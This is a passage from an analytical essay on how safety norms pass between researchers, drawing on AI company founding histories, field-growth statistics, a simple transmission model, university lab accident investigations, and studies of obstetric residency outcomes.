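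Some founders wanted a family-like company whose employees stayed out of loyalty. They hired for cultural fit and relied on coworkers to keep each other in line. Baron and colleagues call this the *commitment* model. Founders who followed the *star* model hired elite people for their long-term potential, gave them challenging work and relied on their professional training to keep them in line. Those who followed the *engineering* model also offered challenging work, but they hired for specific skills and relied on coworkers to keep each other in line. The engineering model was the most common, partly because Baron and colleagues used it as the default when a founder's answer was unclear.

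Under these models, a safety norm might reach a new employee in different ways. In a star company, the employee would have to learn it mainly from earlier training, because the founders leave experts alone. In a commitment or engineering company, coworkers would enforce it. A company with formal procedures could write it down. An AI company that hires stars may have nobody who teaches them to be careful, even if it assumes that somebody will.

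Companies that changed their model lost more employees, and this turnover hurt their later performance. The losses seem to have been heaviest among the most senior staff, whom Baron and colleagues describe as a disenchanted "old guard". They would otherwise have taught newcomers the old norms, so a company that changes its model may lose those norms faster than its leaders intended.

Founders may get their ideas from a former employer. This is called cultural spawning, and a study of the same name, *Cultural Spawning*, examines founders who bring organizational cultures to their startups. The sociologist Damon Phillips found something similar in the genealogy of Silicon Valley law firms. Lawyers who came from firms with women in leadership were more likely to start firms that promoted women. Promotion practices are closer to norms than the patents or writing styles that students share with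 their advisors, because people approve or disapprove of whom a firm promotes.

Still, a founder who runs things the way a former employer did has not necessarily learned to do so there. A lawyer who already believed in promoting women may have chosen to work at a firm that did. Founders also tend to recruit people they already know and agree with. Some founders left because they disliked how their employer did things, and what they learned there may lead them to do things differently.

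### AI companies founded by former colleagues

Anthropic is the best-known company of this kind in AI. Former OpenAI employees started it in 2021, including Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, and Jack Clark, who had led policy. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, helped start Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in 2025.

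At least one practice at Anthropic, holding back a new model, seems to have come from OpenAI. Amodei and Clark were at OpenAI when it delayed the release of GPT-2. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had trained a first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. But Amodei was one of the researchers behind GPT-2, and Clark helped explain the delay in public, so they may have introduced the norm at OpenAI themselves and later brought it to Anthropic.

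The founders' own account fits this reading better. Amodei told *Fortune* in 2023 that a group within OpenAI had come to share the beliefs that models would keep getting better with more computing power and that this wasn't enough without work on safety. The group then left to start a company based on those beliefs, so his account describes selection. They may well have influenced each other at OpenAI, but an interview years later can't show who persuaded whom. Anthropic also competes with OpenAI for customers and staff, so its founders have an interest in saying they cared more about safety.

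Their departure resembles the loss of the old guard that Baron and colleagues observed. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and lost this group of senior people less than two years later. But Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that they had not left because they opposed commercialization or the company's deal with Microsoft. He said the disagreement was more about how to go about it.

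Companies started by former OpenAI staff had quite different plans when they launched. Safe Superintelligence said it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence, while Thinking Machines said it would publish papers and code often. These companies are too few to prove much, and their founders had different jobs at OpenAI, but it seems likely that each founder's beliefs mattered more than OpenAI's culture.

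Founders' influence on the people they hire is even harder to isolate. Anthropic is known for its interest in safety, so many people who care about safety apply there, including graduates of AI safety training programs. If its employees are more careful than another company's, they may have been that way when they arrived. Whether employees were already careful matters less for predicting how carefully a company will act, because founders who hire careful people do end up with a careful company. But it matters a great deal for the field, because a company that only hires people who were already careful leaves fewer of them for other employers.

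An acquisition might help separate an employer's influence from people's choice of employer, as the mergers did for brokers. When an AI company buys a startup and keeps its staff, the staff chose to work for the startup, not the buyer. A researcher could compare how they tested models and reported flaws before and after the purchase with what staff at similar startups did over the same period. The comparison would have to allow for any new rules the buyer introduced, since employees can follow a rule without accepting the norm behind it.

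### What colleagues may have learned from the OpenAI dismissals

Bercovitz remarked that universities are hard to change because, unlike companies, they can't just threaten to fire people who disobey. A dismissal can show the remaining employees which norms an employer is willing to enforce. OpenAI's firing of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October 2026 is an unusually public example in AI safety.

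OpenAI said it fired the three for breaching its information policies and denied that the firings were about safety. The three said they had followed the working norms of the time, and they accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, the outside evaluator, was the job. In their open letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the firings had made people less willing to disagree openly about safety.

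The lesson colleagues take from this depends on which account they believe. Those who accept OpenAI's version may conclude that they should handle confidential information more carefully, which is itself a safety norm when the information is dangerous. Colleagues who believe the three researchers may decide to say as little as possible to outside evaluators. A new employee who knows only that three safety researchers lost their jobs after a dispute about sensitive information could easily do both.

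Dismissals like this are rare, and by Gerken's reasoning about brokers, people learn most from rare events. One firing could therefore outweigh many ordinary days on which employees spoke to evaluators and nothing happened. The evidence from medical schools suggests that cooperation with evaluators might become partly symbolic. Employees worried about their managers could follow every written procedure for working with METR and still volunteer much less than before. But it is also possible that little will change. People who worked closely with the three may know enough about what happened to see no risk to themselves, and a team with strong norms of its own may carry on as it did.

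No one has measured the effect on colleagues. OpenAI could estimate it from records it probably already has, for example by comparing how often employees raised safety objections in writing, and how quickly they answered evaluators' questions, before and after October. If the dismissals discouraged people, the change should be largest on teams that deal with outside evaluators. The company would also need to look at who resigned and who stopped applying.

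## What rapid growth does to a shared norm

A newcomer can learn a norm from an advisor or coworker only if that person already holds it, and in a fast-growing field many advisors and coworkers are new themselves. Publication records partly support the common claim that AI research is full of beginners, although many of the new names belong to people who have done research before.

### How many AI researchers are new

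Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, found that the number of people who posted computer science papers on arXiv nearly doubled, from about 156,000 in 2021 to 309,000 in 2025. About two thirds of the 2025 authors had posted their first such paper after 2021, and more than half of the 2021 authors posted nothing in 2025. AI and closely related subjects account for about 70% of the growth in computer science papers since the early 2010s.

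About three quarters of the people who first posted a computer science paper on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere, most often in computer science. Among those who joined in 2024 with publications only in other fields, about 40% came from medicine and the life sciences and 35% from engineering. Some of them have presumably worked under strict safety rules and may bring those habits with them. But beginners are becoming a larger share of newcomers, since the number arriving with no earlier publications on record grew about 21-fold between 2010 and 2024, compared with 7-fold for people who had already published in computer science.

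People who arrived after 2021 made up 66% of the 2025 authors but wrote only about 44% of the papers, if credit for each paper is split equally among its authors. About nine in ten of the most prolific authors were already active in 2021.

Of the people who first published in computer science between 2010 and 2022, 91% had at least one coauthor who had published in the field before. On average, 71% of those with an experienced coauthor published again within three years, compared with 52% of those who started with only other beginners. However, a single earlier paper was enough to count as experience, so the experienced coauthor could have been a second-year student.

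The earlier boom in deep learning, which took off in 2013, followed a similar course. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), teams that published at two leading machine learning conferences just after the boom began tended to be more experienced than earlier teams. Over the next few years they took on many new collaborators and often kept working with them. Newcomers who join an existing team and stay have a reasonable chance to learn its norms.

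None of these counts separates students from professors, but figures from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference, are a rough sign that experienced people are in short supply. ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 19,525 submissions, up from 11,603 the year before. The number of reviewers rose only from 18,325 to 21,674, so there were 42% more submissions per reviewer. The number of area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, nearly doubled from 823 to 1,634, so at least 811 of them had not done the job at ICLR in 2025. Reviewers and area chairs enforce some of the field's norms, and many of them are evidently still learning how to do it.

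AI safety is a much smaller field. According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the equivalent of about 400 people worked on it full-time in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Technical staff grew from 300 to 600, and staff in areas such as policy and advocacy from 100 to 500. The totals imply growth of 40% a year, but the later count includes organizations that the earlier one missed. Curves fitted to the new data give 21% a year for technical staff, 24% for the number of technical organizations and about 30% for non-technical staff. These rates may be too low because they were calculated as if every organization had always been its present size. For example, Google DeepMind's 30 technical safety staff are counted in every year from 2010.

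The headcounts are educated guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work. One reader noticed that revisions had consistently raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the current number of technical staff might be 50–100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 instead of 600. The founding dates are more reliable, and more than 40 of the roughly 70 technical organizations listed date from 2022 or later. Many people in AI safety therefore have no long-serving colleagues, and depend on the founders and on what they each learned elsewhere.

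Another reader estimated that the number of people working to make AI more capable was growing by 30–40% a year. If that group grew by 35% a year and technical safety staff by 21%, the ratio of safety staff to capabilities staff would fall by about 42% in five years. People who don't specialize in safety can hold safety norms too, but a smaller share of them would have a specialist nearby to learn from.

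### The shortage of supervisors

MATS Research, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees described many talented junior researchers and too few senior people to supervise them. Even an organization with enough money could not simply hire more juniors, because each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number well.

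Many organizations had responded by hiring only people who needed little supervision. They relied heavily on having worked with a candidate themselves or on a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had. This probably protects an organization's own norms, since people who come through trusted colleagues are likely to share them. It does less for the wider field, because a promising graduate whom every safety organization turns down may well join a product team and adopt its standard for how much testing is enough.

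AI tools may change how many juniors the field needs. The people interviewed expected demand for junior staff who carry out technical work to fall within two to five years. They also said senior engineers got more out of AI coding tools because they noticed and corrected badly designed code, which junior engineers often accepted.

Hiring fewer juniors would mean more attention for each, but juniors become the next decade's supervisors, so a field that stopped hiring them would eventually have a worse shortage of supervisors. Juniors also learn what counts as careful partly by doing routine work and having a senior researcher correct it. If the senior researcher gives that work to an AI system instead, the corrections may be just as good, but no junior will see them.

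MATS Research describes its report as a synthesis of impressions, and the report's predictions about hiring could easily be wrong. MATS also has a stake in the subject, since it trains the people these organizations hire. But a training program has little reason to exaggerate a fall in demand for junior staff, so that part of the report seems more credible because it comes from MATS.

### A model of a growing field

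A simple model can illustrate what growth could do to a norm, but the numbers put into it are all invented or borrowed for convenience.

Suppose a share *p* of a field's members hold a safety norm, such as testing a model before releasing it. Each year a share *e* of the members leave, whether or not they hold the norm, and enough newcomers arrive for the field to grow at a rate *g*. A newcomer already holds the norm with probability *a*. Each newcomer who doesn't hold it gets a supervisor drawn at random from the field, and learns the norm with probability *t* if the supervisor holds it. Nobody gains or loses the norm after their first year.

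For every person in the field this year, 1 − *e* stay and *g* + *e* arrive. The share holding the norm next year is

*p*<sub>next</sub> = [(1 − *e*)*p* + (*g* + *e*)(*a* + (1 − *a*)*tp*)] / (1 + *g*).

A hypothetical field has 1,000 members, 900 of whom hold the norm. Each year 10% of its members leave, but it still grows by 24%, the estimated rate for technical safety organizations. After a year, 900 of the original members remain, 810 of whom hold the norm, and 340 newcomers have joined. If *a* is 0.2, 68 newcomers already hold the norm when they arrive and 272 do not. Nine in ten of those 272 get a supervisor who holds it, and if *t* is 0.8, about 196 of them learn it. The field now has 1,240 members, and 1,074 of them, or 87%, hold the norm.

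The table gives the results for other growth rates, with everything else unchanged. According to Li and colleagues, the number of ICLR authors rose 25-fold between 2017 and 2025, which is a growth rate of about 50% a year.

| Yearly growth | Newcomers' share of the field | Share holding the norm after one year | Share after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 89% | 84% |
| 24% | 27% | 87% | 76% |
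| 50% | 40% | 85% | 71% |
| 100% | 55% | 83% | 67% |

Even a field that doubles every year keeps most of its norm for a while. But the share goes on falling in every row, including the one with no growth, and all four fields are heading for the same level. Setting *p*<sub>next</sub> equal to *p* gives the long-run share,

*p** = *a* / (1 − (1 − *a*)*t*),

which is 56% when *a* is 0.2 and *t* is 0.8. The growth rate does not appear in this formula. Growth brings in more newcomers, but each has the same chance of picking up the norm from a given supervisor, so a fast-growing field only reaches the long-run level sooner. With 24% growth, the gap between the current share and the long-run share halves in just under seven years. With 100% growth it takes about three, and with none about nineteen.

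The long-run level is low, even though supervisors succeed four times in five, because failures accumulate. A newcomer who doesn't learn the norm this year may later supervise someone and be unable to pass it on. If no newcomers arrived with the norm (*a* = 0), it would eventually disappear unless supervisors never failed. Even a small supply of people who learned to be careful elsewhere therefore makes a large difference.

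Departures dilute a norm in the same way as growth. A field that didn't grow but replaced 27% of its members each year would lose the norm as fast as the field in the example. Among the arXiv authors, departures could matter about as much as growth. If those who had stopped posting by 2025 left at a steady pace, about 19% left each year, while the total number of authors also grew by about 19% a year. This estimate overstates departures because many people publish only occasionally. More than 36,000 of the 2025 authors posted before 2021, posted nothing in 2021, and later came back.

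### When each supervisor has more newcomers

The example keeps *t* at 0.8 however fast the field grows, but *t* is probably lower when growth is faster, because each supervisor has more newcomers. If a quarter of the people who stay can supervise, each supervisor has about 1.5 newcomers a year at 24% growth and almost five at 100% growth.

If this extra load cut *t* from 0.8 to 0.4, the long-run share would fall from 56% to 29%. A field that doubled in a year would drop from 90% to 67% that year, instead of to 83%. In this model, growth lowers the long-run share only by making supervision worse. That loss could be temporary, because the share would climb back toward 56% if growth slowed and supervisors had time to teach again.

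Nobody seems to have measured how the teaching of safety norms changes with supervision load, but there is good evidence on careers. In *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (2022), an earlier version of the 2025 research on large groups, Xing, Fan and colleagues combined the Academic Family Tree with publication records for 309,654 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They measured the size of a student's group as the number of people the same mentor trained within five years of the student's graduation. They classed groups in the top quarter for their year as big and those in the bottom quarter as small. A student "survived" if they trained at least one student of their own within 25 years.

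In the 1990s, students from big groups had a 30–40% lower survival rate than students from small groups. The difference remained when Xing and colleagues compared students with similar early publication records and similar mentors. It disappeared when they shuffled students among mentors at random, so the way they had divided the groups did not create it. Students of mentors who published more were also less likely to survive.

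Xing and colleagues think the mentor's attention explains this. In big groups, the students who survived had written more papers with the mentor during training than those who dropped out. In small groups there was no noticeable difference, perhaps because everyone got a fair amount of the mentor's time. That fits the idea that *t* falls with load. But a busy mentor may write papers with the students who already look most promising, in which case the joint papers are a sign of talent and not a cause of survival. Students in big groups may also have had more classmates competing for the same few posts.

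A student can also absorb a norm without much of the supervisor's time. If all fifteen members of a group log their failed experiments, a new member will probably learn to do so from them. Heavier advising loads should do the most harm to norms that only the supervisor can teach, such as how to decide whether a result is too dangerous to publish.

### When supervisors are not typical of the field

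In a big group, a mentor may give most of their attention to the students who later become mentors. For example, an advisor who holds the norm might work closely with three students, for whom *t* is 0.8, and barely see another seven, for whom it is 0.2. If *a* is again 0.2, about 84% of the favored students and 36% of the rest will end up with the norm, for an average of 50%. If only the favored three become supervisors, the norm will be far more common among the next generation of supervisors than in the group as a whole.

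Who becomes a supervisor can matter as much as how well supervisors teach. In the model, if people who hold the norm are twice as likely as others to supervise, the long-run share who hold it rises from 56% to 75%. If they are half as likely, the share falls to 32%.

It is hard to say which case is closer to AI. A researcher who insists on more testing may publish more slowly and wait longer to lead a team, but an organization that values care may promote them first. Either way, a company could choose different supervisors much faster than it could improve everyone's teaching.

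Supervisors also differ from the field as a whole because they are older. Suppose 90% of them hold a norm that they learned when the field was small and close-knit. As long as newcomers learn from them, about 78% of each new cohort will hold the norm, even if the share across the whole field is much lower. A norm could therefore persist for years during a boom and start to decline only when there are too few of these supervisors to train the newcomers.

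Fast growth brings that moment closer. If 10% of members leave each year, people with at least three years in the field make up 73% of it when it isn't growing, 38% when it grows by 24% a year and 9% when it doubles every year. A field that doubles every year has to use recent arrivals as supervisors, as ICLR probably had to when it doubled its number of area chairs. In such a field, a first-year researcher's supervisor may have learned the norm only the year before, or not learned it at all.

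### Learning after the first year

The result that growth doesn't change the long-run share depends on the assumption that people never change after their first year. Harrison and Carroll (2021), in *Culture and Demography in Organizations*, use a more realistic model, in which hiring, socialization and turnover shape a company's culture. In their model, employees keep absorbing the culture from managers and colleagues for as long as they stay.

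Like the norm in the simpler model, cultures in their computer simulations settle into an equilibrium even when a company grows fast and loses many people. But cultures are stronger in shrinking companies, because these companies hire few newcomers and the people who remain have had longer to absorb the culture. In simulated mergers, the two cultures also blend faster when the combined staff is shrinking than when it is growing.

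The simple model gives a similar result if we add a 5% chance each year that a member who stays in the field without holding the norm picks it up from colleagues. The long-run share of members who hold the norm is then 87% in a field shrinking by 5% a year, 80% in one with no growth, 68% in one growing by 24% a year and 60% in one that doubles each year. Growth now lowers the long-run share even if supervisors teach as well as ever, because more members are too new to have picked up the norm from colleagues.

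Growth can instead help a norm if experienced people tend to abandon it, because growth replaces lapsed veterans with people who have just learned the norm. Such lapses seem possible, since some financial advisors' conduct worsened after a merger.

A company's managers can also decide whom to hire and what to reward, while nobody runs AI research as a whole. Harrison and Carroll's results therefore apply better within OpenAI or Anthropic than across the field.

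Experienced AI researchers do change their habits. Jurgens (2026) studied where researchers in natural language processing publish, in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*. Until 2020, established researchers placed nearly 80% of their papers at the field's own conferences and journals. By 2025 the figure was 63%, and most of the difference had gone to general machine learning conferences. The shift was much the same at every career stage.

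Among new researchers who started with at least three first-author papers, the share publishing mostly at general machine learning conferences also rose, from 5% in 2019 to 21% in 2024. Jurgens found that newcomers were increasingly likely to publish there even after accounting for their advisors' preferred venues. They were probably attracted by citations, since a paper gets an estimated 75–118% more at a general conference than it would at a specialist one.

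Where to publish is more a matter of custom than of safety, but the example shows how easily the effect of growth can be misread. Someone who looked only at newcomers might have concluded that growth was weakening an old custom, when veterans were dropping it too. If following a safety norm began to reduce researchers' citations or take up their time, people of every age might abandon it, and better supervision would not solve the problem. To learn whether newcomers or a wider change explains a decline, a researcher could survey the same people over several years and measure how much of it comes from people who changed and how much from newcomers replacing those who left.

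### When two norms compete

In the model so far, people who don't hold the norm teach nothing. Real advisors who don't believe in testing may well teach their students to release a model quickly and fix it later. *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) studies this kind of competition, but with parents and children. Each parent has one child and tries to pass on one of two traits. If the parent fails, the child copies someone chosen at random from the population.

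Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, write the basic equation as

*dq*/*dt* = *q*(1 − *q*)(τ<sub>a</sub> − τ<sub>b</sub>),

where *q* is the share of people with trait *a*, *t* here stands for time, and τ<sub>a</sub> and τ<sub>b</sub> are the chances that parents with each trait pass it on directly. If these chances are fixed, the trait that parents pass on more successfully eventually takes over completely. The change is fastest when the population is evenly split, and slow when nearly everyone agrees.

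A norm can be in long-term decline while almost everyone still holds it. Suppose that advisors who favor testing pass that view on to 30% of their students, and those who favor quick release pass theirs on to 60%. If each generation of students replaces the one before, a testing norm that starts at 90% falls to 87% after one generation and loses its majority only after eight. A generation here lasts from someone's training until their own students take over, so eight generations could take half a century.

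Bisin and Verdier's main contribution was to let parents decide how much effort to put into passing on their traits. They assume that parents judge a child's choices by the parents' own values, which they call "imperfect empathy." An advisor with imperfect empathy wants students to test their models even if the students would be happier with an extra paper. Parents put in less effort when their trait is common, because their children will probably pick it up from others anyway, and more when they are in a small minority.

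Under these conditions neither trait disappears. In the simplest version, the long-run share with trait *a* is

*q** = Δ*V*<sub>a</sub> / (Δ*V*<sub>a</sub> + Δ*V*<sub>b</sub>),

where Δ*V* measures how much parents with a given trait mind if their child ends up with the other one. If advisors who favor testing mind three times as much as their rivals, three quarters of the field will end up favoring it.

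This is fairly encouraging for safety norms, since advisors would put more effort into teaching them as they became rarer. But it also suggests how rapid growth could weaken even a widespread norm. When nearly everyone tests their models, an advisor can reasonably leave it to labmates to show a new student how. If the field then doubles, many of those labmates will be new too, and advisors may take a while to notice that they need to teach testing themselves. The equation leaves out this delay because it assumes that advisors adjust at once.

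The theory also predicts a different outcome if a norm gets easier to teach as it becomes more common. An advisor may easily persuade students to report flaws when every other group does, but find it nearly impossible when no other group does. Bisin and Verdier note that this pattern pushes a population toward a single trait, so a safety norm might survive only if it started out popular enough. Both patterns seem plausible in AI. Perhaps advisors work harder for practices they can teach within their own group, such as testing, than for those that depend on other groups, such as withholding a method.

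Their assumption that each parent has one child fits research badly. Suppose that both kinds of advisor always pass on their norm, but those who favor quick release train twice as many students. The odds in favor of testing would halve with each generation, and a 90% majority would shrink to 53% in three. In a growing field, the advisors who can take on the most newcomers strongly influence what the field will believe. Funders may therefore have reason to care how many students careful advisors can take, as well as how well they teach them. Bisin and Verdier find that a mixture of traits can survive such differences in family size if minorities still teach harder, though the balance between the traits may change.

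Some researchers would publish a dangerous method immediately, some would keep it secret, and others would warn the people affected and publish after a delay. Bisin and Verdier's review describes a model by Wu and Zhang with two extreme views and a moderate one. The moderates die out if people at each extreme dislike the opposite extreme at least twice as much as they dislike the moderates, because the extremists then put more effort into passing on their views. If the difference is smaller, all three views survive. Software security has long kept to the middle position, which suggests that a compromise can last when people on both sides can accept it.

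## Safety habits learned in chemistry laboratories and hospitals

Studies of research integrity mostly rely on people's accounts of their own conduct. But carelessness in a chemistry laboratory or a maternity ward can cause injuries, which are usually recorded. Serious laboratory accidents are rare, so the most detailed evidence from chemistry comes from official investigations of a few of them. Births are common enough for researchers to compare thousands of doctors by where they trained.

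### How Sheri Sangji learned to use the syringe

On December 29, 2008, Sheharbano "Sheri" Sangji, a 23-year-old research associate at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was using a plastic syringe to draw up tert-butyllithium, a chemical that catches fire on contact with air. The plunger came out, the liquid spilled onto her hands and torso, and she died of her burns 18 days later.

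In *Investigation Report*, Baudendistel (2009) examined Sangji's training on behalf of California's workplace safety agency. Sangji had worked at UCLA for four days when her supervisor, the chemistry professor Patrick Harran, first assigned her a reaction that used the chemical. Harran said that a postdoctoral researcher had trained her during that reaction and that his group followed the manufacturer's written instructions. He later acknowledged that the instructions were only a "general reference" and that researchers learned to handle the chemical from their predecessors. He had never checked what the postdoc taught Sangji. The postdoc did not specifically remember training her in the syringe method and did not believe he had ever read the instructions.

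The manufacturer recommends a needle one to two feet long, so that the bottle can stay upright in a clamp, and advises letting gas pressure fill the syringe. Sangji's needle was about two inches long, so she had to tilt the bottle or lay it on its side, and she pulled the plunger by hand. She was also trying to draw about 53 milliliters into a 60-milliliter syringe, although the usual advice is to use a syringe with at least twice the capacity of the volume being transferred. Many of her mistakes matched the postdoc's own practice, so Baudendistel inferred that he had given her some guidance.

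That inference is plausible, but two colleagues who take their needles from the same drawer will both use short ones even if neither copies the other. Harran also confirmed that his group accepted pulling the plunger by hand, so Sangji could have learned that from anyone in the group. It hardly mattered for her safety whom she copied. Nobody compared her technique with the written instructions, so nobody was likely to notice a mistake she had learned from a colleague.

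Baudendistel was building a criminal case. LAist reports that a judge let charges against Harran go forward and that his attorneys tried to discredit the investigator. Harran later entered a deferred prosecution agreement. Still, much of the evidence about Sangji's training comes from Harran's and the postdoc's own statements.

### What laboratory heads and their staff report

Sangji wasn't wearing a lab coat when the fire started. Harran said that he encouraged people to wear them and had always seen her in one. His researchers said that, with few exceptions, people did not routinely wear them, that Sangji didn't either, and that Harran knew this and did not enforce any rule. He generally visited the laboratory three or four times a day. Baudendistel found orders for only three lab coats for a group of about seven, all placed before Sangji arrived.

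A survey of laboratory heads alone could easily miss a disagreement like this. Even if the survey included their staff, both groups might describe the rule when asked what they do, so someone should also visit unannounced and count how many people are wearing lab coats.

UCLA's safety office already knew that staff in nearly all its laboratories often worked without lab coats, and regarded this as "part of the culture". It had investigated at least two earlier fires or explosions that injured researchers who weren't wearing them. The Los Angeles Times' *Serious lab accident at UCLA in 2007 was not reported* describes a student whose polyester shirt melted onto his chest and who spent a week in the hospital. The state learned of the accident only when an investigator came across it in UCLA's records. Nobody will ever know whether Sangji's death could have been prevented, according to Neal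 Langerman, a safety consultant quoted in the article, but other laboratories couldn't learn from the 2007 accident without hearing about it.

### Academic and industrial laboratories

Sangji had worked at Norac Pharma, a chemical company, for part of the summer before she joined UCLA. According to the company's records, it supervised her closely and did not let her work independently "due to her limited laboratory experience". A few months later she had little more experience, but at UCLA she was working unsupervised, on a reaction three times as large as the one she had done in October. UCLA gave graduate students a safety orientation of about two hours but gave Sangji, a staff member, no general safety training. It also didn't require professors to take safety training before they ran a laboratory.

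This is only one company and one professor's group, and Norac may have had its own reasons to describe its supervision favorably. But industry has more formal methods for deciding what a newcomer may do. The Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, a federal investigation of a later accident, notes that chemical companies had used organized hazard evaluations for more than 30 years. One industry manual describes 12 methods in 550 pages. Universities had no comparable guidance. Unlike a factory, which repeats the same process, a research group may change its experiment every day, and its students often work with different hazards.

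Undergraduate courses may make this worse. The board quotes a textbook by Hill and Finster, who point out that students follow procedures someone else has already made safe, and so "get trained not to think as much about safety". Someone who learned machine learning from course assignments, with the data and tests supplied, might also start research with little practice in thinking about safety.

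AI companies have resources and managers like those in industry, but much of their work changes as fast as a university's. A rule about when new employees should stop and ask someone senior would probably suit these companies better than a fixed list of approved procedures.

### A limit that the students never heard about

In January 2010 a fifth-year doctoral student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers when a compound he was stirring exploded. The two professors in charge of his project, which was on detecting explosives, had forbidden anyone to make more than 100 milligrams of such a compound. They told some students in person and assumed senior students would tell the newer ones. None of the students the Chemical Safety Board interviewed knew of a strict limit. They believed they should use "very small amounts", which they took to mean 200 to 300 milligrams.

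The students had kept a vague version of the norm without the number that made it useful. Similarly, new members of an AI team might all agree that they should test a model before release without knowing which result should stop the release.

The injured student and a first-year student he was mentoring then decided to make about 10 grams, roughly 100 times the professors' limit, so that one batch would be enough for all their tests. They didn't ask the professors, and no rule required them to. They had found that small amounts did not explode on impact when wet with water or hexane, and wrongly assumed that a larger amount would behave the same way. AI researchers take a similar risk if they assume a precaution that worked on a small model will work on a much larger one.

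About three years before the explosion, someone in the same research groups had confused two units and made 30 grams of an explosive. When this came out at a group meeting, the professor immediately divided the material into smaller, safer quantities. The student who was later injured witnessed the exchange, but he may have concluded that the error was in the units and not in the amount. Some of the other students did not hear about the incident until after the explosion. The board thinks that written procedures, repeated to each new student, might have made the explosion less likely.

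Even a striking example from a senior person can fail to teach the right lesson. An advisor who stops a risky experiment may need to explain why, and say what would have been acceptable, so that students can apply the lesson to other experiments.

### The hidden curriculum

Medical educators use the term *hidden curriculum* for what trainees learn from how senior people behave rather than from what those people tell them. At Texas Tech, most chemistry graduate students had received no formal safety instruction except a 1991 video for undergraduates, which they watched before working as teaching assistants.

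The students had far more opportunity to watch their professors. Students in the laboratory decided for themselves when to wear goggles, depending on how dangerous a task seemed, and several relied on ordinary glasses, which don't protect against an impact. The professors made similar choices, and the board concluded that they were "modeling the behavior". The injured student had worn goggles to break up clumps in the compound, but he took them off when he finished and then came back to stir it once more without them.

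The board can't show that he would have put the goggles back on if his professors had always worn theirs. Professors and students may both avoid goggles because they are uncomfortable. But a student who sees a respected chemist work for years in ordinary glasses without injury has some evidence, however misleading, that goggles are optional.

People also learn from what senior colleagues ask about. The group's weekly meetings were mainly about experimental results, and professors did not consistently review laboratory notebooks. Some professors thought safety inspectors were "building a case" against them, or said they could not "babysit" their students. Any students who heard such remarks could reasonably have concluded that inspections were a nuisance.

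In AI, an advisor could praise incident reporting in a lecture but discourage it by never asking about failed tests. This would fit Melissa Anderson's view that the everyday environment affects conduct far more than integrity courses do.

### Student-led safety teams

Students can also take over some of the teaching. At the University of Minnesota, graduate students and postdocs in chemistry and chemical engineering formed a safety team with the chemical company Dow. In such teams, each research group has a student safety officer who meets regularly with officers from other groups. The officers can compare practices and share accounts of near-misses that would otherwise stay in one laboratory.

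A fellow student may notice missing goggles more often than a professor who works on another floor, and may find it easier to mention them. The study of brokers after mergers also found somewhat weak evidence that people are more influenced by coworkers of a similar age. But a student officer has little authority over a professor, who can undo the officer's work by ignoring it.

Most evidence about these teams comes from the departments that run them, and it describes the teams' activities better than it shows whether anyone's conduct changed. People who volunteer to run a safety team were probably careful already. A convincing test would use unannounced visits to count how many people wear eye protection before and after a team starts, both in its department and in similar departments without a team. Accident reports alone would be a poor measure, because a team that persuaded people to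 report more accidents would appear to have made the laboratories more dangerous.

### Obstetricians and where they trained

US doctors train in a specialty through a *residency*, several years of supervised hospital work after medical school. *Evaluating Residency Programs by Whether They Produce Good Doctors* (Asch, 2009) summarizes a study by Asch and colleagues on whether patients fare differently depending on where their obstetrician trained. The study used hospital records of 4.9 million births in Florida and New York between 1992 and 2007. The 4,124 obstetricians who delivered the babies had trained in 107 residency programs.

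Asch and colleagues counted complications for the mother, such as severe tearing, hemorrhage and infection. They adjusted each program's rate for differences in patients, doctors and hospitals, including the mother's other illnesses and the doctor's years of experience, then ranked the programs. Women whose doctors trained in the best fifth of programs had a 10.3% risk of a major complication, compared with 13.6% for the worst fifth.

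Asch and colleagues ranked the programs on the same outcome they then compared, so some gap was bound to appear. Even if programs made no difference, some would have better graduates by luck and end up in the top group. Luck doesn't easily explain why programs whose graduates had few complications of one kind also tended to have few of other kinds, though a program that happened to have a few excellent graduates could do well on every measure.

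The best programs may also attract the best students. To test whether this explained the rankings, Asch and colleagues adjusted for the doctors' scores on medical licensing exams, which people typically take near the start of residency. Complete scores were available for 74% of the doctors, and the adjustment left the rankings largely unchanged. This counts against the idea that the top programs simply recruited people who knew more medicine, but it doesn't rule out selection, because the exams measure knowledge better than manual skill or caution.

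MDedge's *Obstetric Residencies Ranked by Grads' Skills* reports another limitation that Asch and colleagues acknowledged. A program's graduates from the 1960s may have had different teachers and learned different techniques from those of the 1990s. Combining them could hide real differences between programs at any one time. *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* later examined 97 studies, and the study by Asch and colleagues was the only one that related patients' outcomes to where their doctor had trained.

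### Comparing doctors in the same hospital

Graduates of good programs may work in good hospitals, where the nurses and equipment prevent some complications regardless of who the doctor is. Kissel and Roy (2025), in *The Role of Physician Training in Racial Disparities in Maternal Healthcare*, reduced the influence of these hospital differences by comparing doctors from different programs who worked at the same hospital in the same month. They studied births from 2015 to 2019 covered by Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes.

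Labor usually starts unpredictably, and doctors at a hospital take turns on duty, so chance largely determines which doctor delivers a baby. Kissel and Roy checked this and found that patients' characteristics barely predicted where their doctor had trained, which suggests that the assignment of patients to doctors was close to random.

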